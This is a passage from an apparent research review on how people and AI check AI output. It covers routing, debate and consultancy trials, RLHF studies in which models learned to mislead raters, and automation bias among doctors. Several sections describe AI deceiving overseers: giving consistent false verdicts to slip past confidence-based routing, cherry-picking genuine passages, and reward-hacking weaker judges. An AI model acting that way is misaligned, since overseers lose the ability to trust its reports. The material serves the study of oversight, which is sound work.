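Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much routing could improve accuracy. They collected 3,957 questions on which both people and AI make mistakes, from factual questions to judgments of whether an AI is being deceptive. Groups of three people scored 62.5% by vote, and Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions. A router that sent exactly those questions to people and the rest to Sonnet would therefore score 78.0%.

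Real routers got almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The confidence scores weren't good enough at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Calibrating the scores better didn't necessarily improve this separation.

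No simple routing rule can be safe everywhere, and part of the reason is mathematical. In an invented example, an AI and a person each judge 100 statements. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each is 90% sure of half their verdicts and 60% sure of the other half. The rule is to trust whoever is more sure.

| Statements (25 of each) | AI right | Person right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure | 25 | 25 | 25 |
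| Only the AI sure | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Only the person sure | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither sure | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 70 |

The rule does worse than either of them because each happens to be most accurate when the other is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version for yes-or-no questions. Any rule that uses only calibrated confidence will sometimes do worse than every member of the team, unless it essentially always follows the same member. Such a rule can still safely switch to another member who is completely certain, since a calibrated judge is always right when completely certain. Researchers therefore can't rely on calibration alone and have to measure how people's and AI's mistakes overlap on the task at hand, though the theorem doesn't show that routing usually fails.

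### Why people should check at all

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to pay for human checkers even if an AI checker is more accurate than people and the gain from routing is shrinking.

**People and AI make different mistakes.** An AI can be better than people overall and still fail unexpectedly on particular problems. A model in training might also learn to exploit an AI checker's blind spots, which would be harder if people with different weaknesses were checking too. In Shi and colleagues' results, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, which supports the idea that people add variety. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar pattern in more than 40,000 diagnoses, where mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI alone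 because people and AI made different errors.

AI help can destroy this variety, though. When Shi and colleagues showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers, with a reason for each, the groups' accuracy on questions that Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. (The researchers caution that comparisons between these conditions don't prove that the help caused the change.)

A second AI may also be a cheaper way to add a checker that makes different mistakes. Li and colleagues used a fast AI judge called JEV and passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs of answers, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. A typical case took about a quarter of a second in a live test, while Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters needed more than two minutes per sentence. But the task was to pick the better of two answers, which is easier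 in some ways than deciding whether a sentence is true. When the AI judges had to evaluate prose without a reference, they were all close to guessing but still confident. Passing uncertain cases between AIs won't catch mistakes that all of them make confidently.

**People are the source of human values.** Jain and colleagues argue that values keep changing and that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. This is a good reason to involve people in deciding how an AI should behave, but a weaker reason to involve them in fact-checking, because whether strawberries contain vitamin C doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Values do affect some checks, such as whether an amount is "significant" or whether a recommendation is reasonable and widely held, which is how the experiment's rules define an accurate recommendation.

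One could object to relying on people even for questions about values, because people are inconsistent. Even if an AI could predict a panel's decisions without convening it, somebody would still have to compare those predictions with the decisions of real panels, especially in new situations, where the AI has the least to go on.

**People may be easier to trust.** A very capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checking, for example by approving false claims that serve its own aims. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have long guarded against dishonest people and have very little experience with dishonest AI.

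This is probably the strongest of the three reasons, because it applies even if the AI is better at checking facts. But it is also an argument against relying on confidence-based routing, in which the AI's confidence determines what people see. An AI could hide a false claim by giving the same wrong verdict in all 50 attempts, and no person would look at it. People would also have to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

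Spot-checking the sentences that the AI keeps would require experts as well as a crowd. On the 1,638 sentences that the AI kept in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the people's majority vote was wrong about 18% of the time and the AI about 8%. Most of the alarms people raised by disagreeing with the AI would therefore have been false, and better-trained checkers would have to settle the disagreements.

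## Judging claims that an AI argues for

In most experiments so far, the AI's errors were accidental, and the AI gained nothing when a person believed them. Human overseers also have to deal with AI systems that gain from being believed, such as a model whose training rewards approval. Of these, safety researchers worry most about a capable model with aims of its own.

An honest system tends to leave clues when it is wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer four hard two-choice questions each with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's first answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions, but people still got 72 of those 192 questions right. In 40 of the 72 conversations, they had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to the right answer.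 Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions would fail against a competent deceiver, because its answers would be consistent.

### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, an AI argues for an assigned answer, and a person (the judge) decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy began as a baseline for testing other methods, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, since one model gives an answer and one person decides whether to accept it.

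In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, but the opponent only has to show the judge one flaw in it. Suppose one AI argues that strawberries are a poor source of vitamin C because a research review found only 5 mg per 100 g. The other AI can reply that the same review gives a range of 5 to 50 mg. If exposing a lie is usually this easy, an AI trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

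The argument depends on several premises:

- **The opponent can find the flaw.** Two copies of one model may share a false belief, and then neither will expose it.
- **The flaw is short enough to explain.** A false argument can be so long and tangled that nobody can say where it goes wrong.
- **The judge recognises the flaw once someone points it out.** A judge who can't follow the subject may just pick the more confident speaker.
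- **The two AIs really compete.** If they drift towards the same answer, the judge loses the benefit of having two.

### A test on COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims, which experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks.

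Each person first marked a claim as true or false. They then went through three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which acted as either a single consultant or two debaters, and they could ask it questions. In both set-ups, the AIs had reference sources to cite. Afterwards, the person marked the claim again. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it about where it was, at 60.0%, down from 61.4%.

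For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Sceptics' accuracy rose about as much with debate as everyone else's, from 62.0% to 69.0%. But it also rose with a consultant, from 59.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of people with mainstream views fell. This may be because sceptics were harder to talk out of a correct answer. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, sceptics kept it 61% of the time, compared with 40% for people with mainstream views.

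The two groups' first answers were almost equally accurate, so the experiment is weaker evidence about biased judges than it seems. The claims were narrow, and you can't infer much about cloth masks and aerosols from a person's general view of the pandemic.

The consultancy sessions also give some evidence on whether the truth is easier to argue for:

| Person's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right at the end |
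|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

A single AI consultant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. It then changed the minds of 75% of the people who had started out wrong, but when it argued for a falsehood, it still changed the minds of 51% of those who had started out right.

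Consultancy also made people's confidence less reliable. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates. After consultancy they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%".

No group in the experiment read the reference sources without an AI arguing about them. People gave their first answers before they saw any evidence, so some of the 7-point gain from debate may come from the evidence itself. In Si and colleagues' experiment, plain Wikipedia passages raised accuracy by 14 points, although on different claims. The two opposing reports in Jain and colleagues' experiment didn't help, perhaps because those checkers could already search the web.

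### How often the adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues' consultant was wrong in 230 of its 448 sessions, which is far more often than a current chatbot is wrong on everyday questions. The table above makes it possible to estimate what a better adviser would do. When the consultant was right, people ended up right in 183 of 218 sessions, or 83.9%. When it was wrong, they ended up right in 86 of 230, or 37.4%. If an adviser is right a share *q* of the time and people respond to it in the same way:

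accuracy with adviser = 83.9q + 37.4(1 − q)

This equals debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.70. An adviser that is right more often than that would therefore beat debate.

| Adviser is right | People with the adviser | People who always believe it | People who judge debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% | 70% |

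By coincidence, all three methods meet at about 70%. Above that point, people would score highest by always believing the adviser.

The estimate assumes that people would treat a mostly reliable adviser as they treated this one. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment is a partial check on this assumption, because they told people the chatbot was right most of the time, and its first answer was right on exactly 75% of the questions. The formula predicts 72% accuracy, and people scored 71%. The predictions also match when the questions are split by whether the chatbot's first answer was right. People were right on about 82% of the questions where it was right and 37.5% of those where it was wrong.

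The match is closer than we should expect, given that the questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and that half of the participants had also read arguments for both answers. Even so, it suggests that the formula isn't badly wrong for an adviser that is honest but fallible.

Those arguments for both answers had the same mixed effect as the two-sided explanations in earlier experiments. They helped people when the chatbot was wrong, but overall accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without them. That difference could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had done better than people using "open consultancy", where a modern AI argues for the answer it chooses.

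Researchers who use a consultant that is wrong half the time can defend this as a deliberate stress test. A good consultant is rarely wrong, so researchers would need many more sessions to learn how people handle its wrong answers. A 50–50 split gives equal data on right and wrong answers. It also stops people from scoring well by believing everything, a habit that a deceptive system would exploit.

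A dishonest adviser might also choose when to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims and lies in 50 of them, where lying serves its aims. It is right 95% of the time, so the formula gives 82% accuracy, well above debate. But people would believe about 31 of the 50 lies. If debates on those claims went as well as the average debate, people would believe only about 15. They would also reject many true claims after a debate, so whether debate is better overall depends on how much worse it is to believe those lies than to reject those true claims.

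Researchers also disagree about whether assigning the answer makes a good stress test. The term "open consultancy" comes from Roger, whose 2024 post *Open consultancy* argues that even a scheming AI can safely choose its own side, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. Akbir Khan, who had run debate experiments, disagreed in a reply. He argued that a lone adviser could give a non-expert a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and an equally plausible one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and has to choose by comparing them.

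Khan's objection seems right for subjects the judge can't follow. In his team's experiments, as Recchia and colleagues summarise them, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The 37.4% in the formula will therefore probably fall as models become more persuasive, and an adviser would then need to be right more often to match debate.

### A test on unfamiliar discoveries

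*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The researchers told the debaters to stick to opposing positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same one.

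Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people took part in this condition, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. The group therefore started below the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way choice. This is not very surprising, because Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. But if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed afresh, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. For a group of 92, a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

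Two other groups also judged a debate before they discussed it with people or AI models. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of 10 points is a better estimate than 16, and the combined final score is clearly above guessing. People still chose the false statement about two times in five.

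People's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative. They gave only 28% of their answers with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were right.

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. In one example, people read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then answered a question about an accident in 2000. Someone who had learned from the debate that such aircraft flew should find the second question easier. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that people scored about the same whether or not the final question matched the debate. That comparison is too imprecise to support their claim, since the true difference could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The experiment therefore doesn't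 show that the benefit transfers, although it might.

The answer key has a weakness too. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists in the subjects verified them.

#### AI models as judges

If debate worked with a weaker AI as the judge, developers could use it on far more answers than people have time to read. Carro and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is slightly too strong, since at least one weaker model improved.

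Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could add little and could still persuade them to abandon a right answer. They were also much more accurate than the human judges, with or without a debate. A fair test of oversight would need questions on which the AI judges have as little information as the human judges had.

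*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation, based on tests with programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong models with weaker judges. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

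Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. This avoids the main drawback of two-sided explanations, which make people reject more right answers. The critic could agree with a solution, so correct solutions didn't automatically face an opposing argument. One independent criticism gave nearly all of the benefit, and rebuttals had no measurable effect. The same arrangement is worth trying with people who check ordinary factual claims.

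### Training a model to win approval

An AI can learn to argue for a claim without being instructed to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that raters approve of, usually by rewarding it based on a second model's predictions of that approval. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model can earn more reward by making its wrong answers convincing.

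Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged the models' output before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. These people could read the story or run the program, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

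Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 points but hardly improved the answers. The false-accept rate went up in all three versions of the experiment:

| Task | Source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easy tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

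The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. On the stories, they invented statistics, picked out misleading passages and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, even when the code was wrong. The evaluators were still putting in as much effort, using all their time on the story questions and spending slightly longer on the programs than before.

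For a while, this was a standard example of a danger in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the software had cut the stories so short during training that at least 86% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that gave the rewards was never shown the story. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so there was little left to learn except how to sound convincing.

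Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three versions with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They also tried the newer model with the shortened stories. It learned very little, but the original problem didn't come back, so the problem may have depended on the older model as well as the shortened stories.

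*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The critics answer that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned these choices and presented the set-up as standard practice.

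The critics have the stronger argument about how common the problem is. The experiment does not show that normal RLHF makes models misleading, and we can infer little about current systems from the size of the effect. But the critique does not undermine the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment still usefully demonstrates what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward can tell what is true.

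Debate might make such training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. According to Google DeepMind's summary, convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem. A model trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against the model's answers during training, the judge stayed accurate, and the model reached a higher peak accuracy and maintained it. Without limits on the model and the critic, though, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead. The results are encouraging, but a critic can point to the exact flaw in a mathematical answer, and no people acted as judges.

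### When the AI chooses the evidence

The previous experiments suggest that people should see the evidence but not the AI's opinion. This advice assumes that the evidence is a fair selection. Jain and colleagues' software checked that quotations were genuine, which stops an AI from inventing them but not from leaving out passages that contradict them.

People find such omissions hard to notice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes an earlier experiment in which people played the consultant, and many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could read the whole story, but genuine passages chosen to support a wrong answer still misled some of them.

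An invented example shows how much the selection matters. Suppose there are 20 passages about a claim, and each has an 80% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The checker starts with no idea whether the claim is true, then sees three passages that all support it.

If someone picked the passages at random, three supporting ones are strong evidence. The chance of drawing them is 0.8³ for a true claim and 0.2³ for a false one:

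0.8³ / 0.2³ = 0.512 / 0.008 = 64

The odds are 64 to 1 that the claim is true, a probability of over 98%.

Now suppose that an AI searched all 20 passages for three that support the claim. If the claim is true, it will almost certainly find them. If the claim is false, about four of the 20 passages will support it by chance, and the AI will find at least three 79% of the time. The odds are now:

1 / 0.79 ≈ 1.3

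The probability that the claim is true is only about 56%. The checker sees the same three genuine quotations in both cases, but in the second case they provide almost no evidence for the claim.

Adding an opponent doesn't automatically solve this. If each side may show three passages, the checker will usually see three for and three against, whether the claim is true or false. It would help the checker to know that one side could have shown 16 passages and the other only four. A debater can say so, but the checker then needs a way to confirm the count. This may partly explain why short two-sided summaries make people doubt true claims.

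A better protection is to stop the AI that argues for a claim from choosing which passages to show. A separate system could do the search, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment, or software could show a random sample of the relevant passages. But the separate system might share the first one's errors, and random sampling still requires somebody to decide which passages are relevant.

Checkers can also search for themselves, but knowing the AI's answer may bias their search. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers an AI's answers, 75% of them right, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. People seem to have found support for some detail in the AI's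 argument and taken it as support for the conclusion.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The list didn't help: they scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. This AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but an AI that was could use such a list to send people towards pages that supported its answer.

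Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, and two did very badly. Asking checkers to search before they see the AI's answer might reduce the bias, but ten people are far too few to tell.

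## How checking in experiments differs from checking in use

Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer because someone was paying them to. Few people do that when they ask a chatbot something at home or at work. Fact-checking experiments also differ from ordinary use in other ways that could change how many errors people catch:

- Errors are common. Researchers often arrange for 30% to 50% of the items to be wrong.
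- Checkers know that their job is to judge claims. Most users are trying to get something else done.
- The evidence is often already on the screen, or one click away.
- A missed error costs the checker a small bonus at most.

Some differences give people who check AI output in use an advantage over those in experiments. A doctor who reads an AI's draft knows the patient and has good reason to care about mistakes. Practice and bonuses seemed to help the unassisted raters in Jain and colleagues' study, and people who check AI output for a living get plenty of practice.

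### Why accuracy misleads when errors are rare

Suppose a checker catches 60% of wrong claims and rejects 10% of right ones. If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong:

accuracy = 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w)

Someone who accepts everything without reading it has an accuracy of 1 − w.

| Wrong claims | Checker's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Right claims rejected per error caught | Claims checked per error caught |
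|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 70% | 0.4 | 6 |
| 10% | 87% | 90% | 1.5 | 17 |
| 2% | 89.4% | 98% | 8 | 83 |
| 0.8% | 89.8% | 99.2% | 21 | 208 |

The checker has the same skill in every row. Checking and accepting everything are equally accurate when 0.6w = 0.1(1 − w), which gives w = 1/7, or about 14%. Below that, accepting everything is more accurate. The last row uses the error rate that Aigazine reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims, so judged by accuracy alone, there would be no point in checking a recent chatbot.

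But accuracy treats a missed error and a wrongly rejected claim as equally bad, which they rarely are. When 2% of claims are wrong, checking is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about eight times as much harm as a false rejection (0.098 / 0.012 = 8.2), leaving aside the checker's time. If the claim is a drug dose, a false rejection may lead to an unnecessary phone call to a pharmacist, while a missed error could injure someone. If the claim is an answer for a pub quiz, a missed error is unlikely to be eight times as bad as a false rejection, so the checker might as well accept it.

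The checker's time matters too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests that studies of AI tools should report how serious an error must be before the tool stops being worth using, so that readers can compare this with how serious errors are in their own work. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 / 0.03).

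When 2% of claims are wrong, a rater has to check about 83 claims to catch one error. At two minutes per claim, roughly the pace of Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters, that takes about 167 minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error would do more harm than losing that much time and wrongly rejecting eight correct claims. When 30% of claims are wrong, catching one error takes about 11 minutes.

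An accuracy figure alone isn't enough for these calculations. If researchers report the false-accept and false-rejection rates separately, readers can put in their own error rate and costs. This assumes that both rates stay the same when errors become rare, and they probably don't.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with pictures. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

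Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among 14 radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw had cancer.

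The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the later session. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study. But they had more reason to be careful with what they believed were real patients, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate in the clinic.

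A fact-checker who misses more errors could even score higher on accuracy by raising fewer false alarms. Suppose only 2% of claims are wrong and the checker from the table becomes less suspicious, catching 40% of errors instead of 60% and rejecting 5% of correct claims instead of 10%. Accuracy rises from 89.4% to 93.9%, although the checker catches a third fewer errors.

Checking less may be sensible up to a point. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker checks an AI's draft until more checking would no longer save time overall. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if the worker misses it. When 30% of drafts have an error, the formulas imply that the worker should check each draft for about 18 minutes and will miss 3% of the errors. When 2% of drafts have an error, the worker should check for about four minutes and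 will miss 42% of them. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves.

In both cases, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves this worker time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

Real workers rarely know the AI's error rate, and they can easily guess too low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong guess on an AI reviewer, not on people. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

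People seem to become more careful after they notice a mistake. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, reported checking later tasks more thoroughly after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. If errors are rare, people get few of these reminders to check.

#### More checkers and planted errors

Adding checkers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

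If each checker independently accepts an error with probability *p*, a majority of three accepts it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is higher than *p* whenever *p* is above one half. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only an AI's explanation accepted about 60% of the errors, so a majority vote of three such people would accept about 65%.

Planting known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. When the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and told the students afterwards whether a T had been there, the students missed fewer Ts in the ordinary displays. Similarly, airport software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

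Epping and colleagues also tried a version of this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Only 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When half of the practice images mixed in with them showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of these cells but raised more false alarms.

An employer could mix known false claims into the AI output that staff check, as Huang and colleagues did to test their specialists. This might only help staff catch the kind of error that was planted, though. When Becker and colleagues gave people two different targets to find, planting one did little to help them find the other. Similarly, planting wrong dates may not help staff notice misleading omissions.

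All of this evidence comes from images, so applying it to written claims is an inference. The effect could well be larger with text, because a checker who sees no reason to be suspicious may never look for evidence.

### Few people open the sources

People rarely click the sources cited in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who agreed to be tracked throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary above the usual results. They clicked a source link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those results pages.

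Users also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits versus 15%) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% versus 16%). The summaries may not have caused all of this, because they appeared more often for questions and long searches, and people may behave differently after those.

The 1% figure isn't exact either, because Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries and counted only the first three links in each summary. An unopened link also isn't always a lapse, since someone looking up a film's release year may have little reason to check. Even so, Pew's users checked far less often than the participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment, most of whom opened both documents for every claim. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source, which is closer to everyday use.

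An unopened source can still affect how people judge an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten of their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw relevant citations, while others saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

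Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. Relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points compared with none, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations, small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is much stronger, although the researchers didn't measure whether that trust was warranted.

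People checked a citation on only 9.8% of the answers that had one, and checking just meant moving the mouse over the citation to see its web address. Trust was lower where people had checked, but people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to look, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust. People who saw that a citation was irrelevant didn't trust the chatbot's next answers noticeably less.

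### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors have far more at stake than paid participants, and they know the subject. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that resembled everyday work. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

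According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors mishandled the errors, which suggests a false-accept rate of 65% to 75%. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Three quarters of them considered the drafts safe.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested how faulty AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The trial gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the doctors could also use conventional resources, and about 70% looked at ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

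Other physicians graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with normal advice scored 84.9% and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The faulty advice had errors in only half of the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

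The trial doesn't show over-reliance in the strict sense, because no group worked without AI. Some of the 14-point difference may be due to help the second group didn't receive, rather than harm from the errors.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. The rating averaged the scores of three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

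Confidence scores didn't help in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but those scores came from the same AI that had given the verdict. Several different models are more likely to detect one model's mistake. The errors here may have been easy to detect, though, because the researchers had planted them. Shi and colleagues found that different models tend to make the same natural errors, and the traffic light might stay green for those.

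#### A trial with natural errors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4's own mistakes in the answers they showed participants. They gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI help, and the others saw a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

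Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help. Showing them the diagnosis alone or the list made no statistically significant difference. GPT-4 on its own did better than all four groups.

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis:

- 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis
- 30% of the time when they also saw its reasoning
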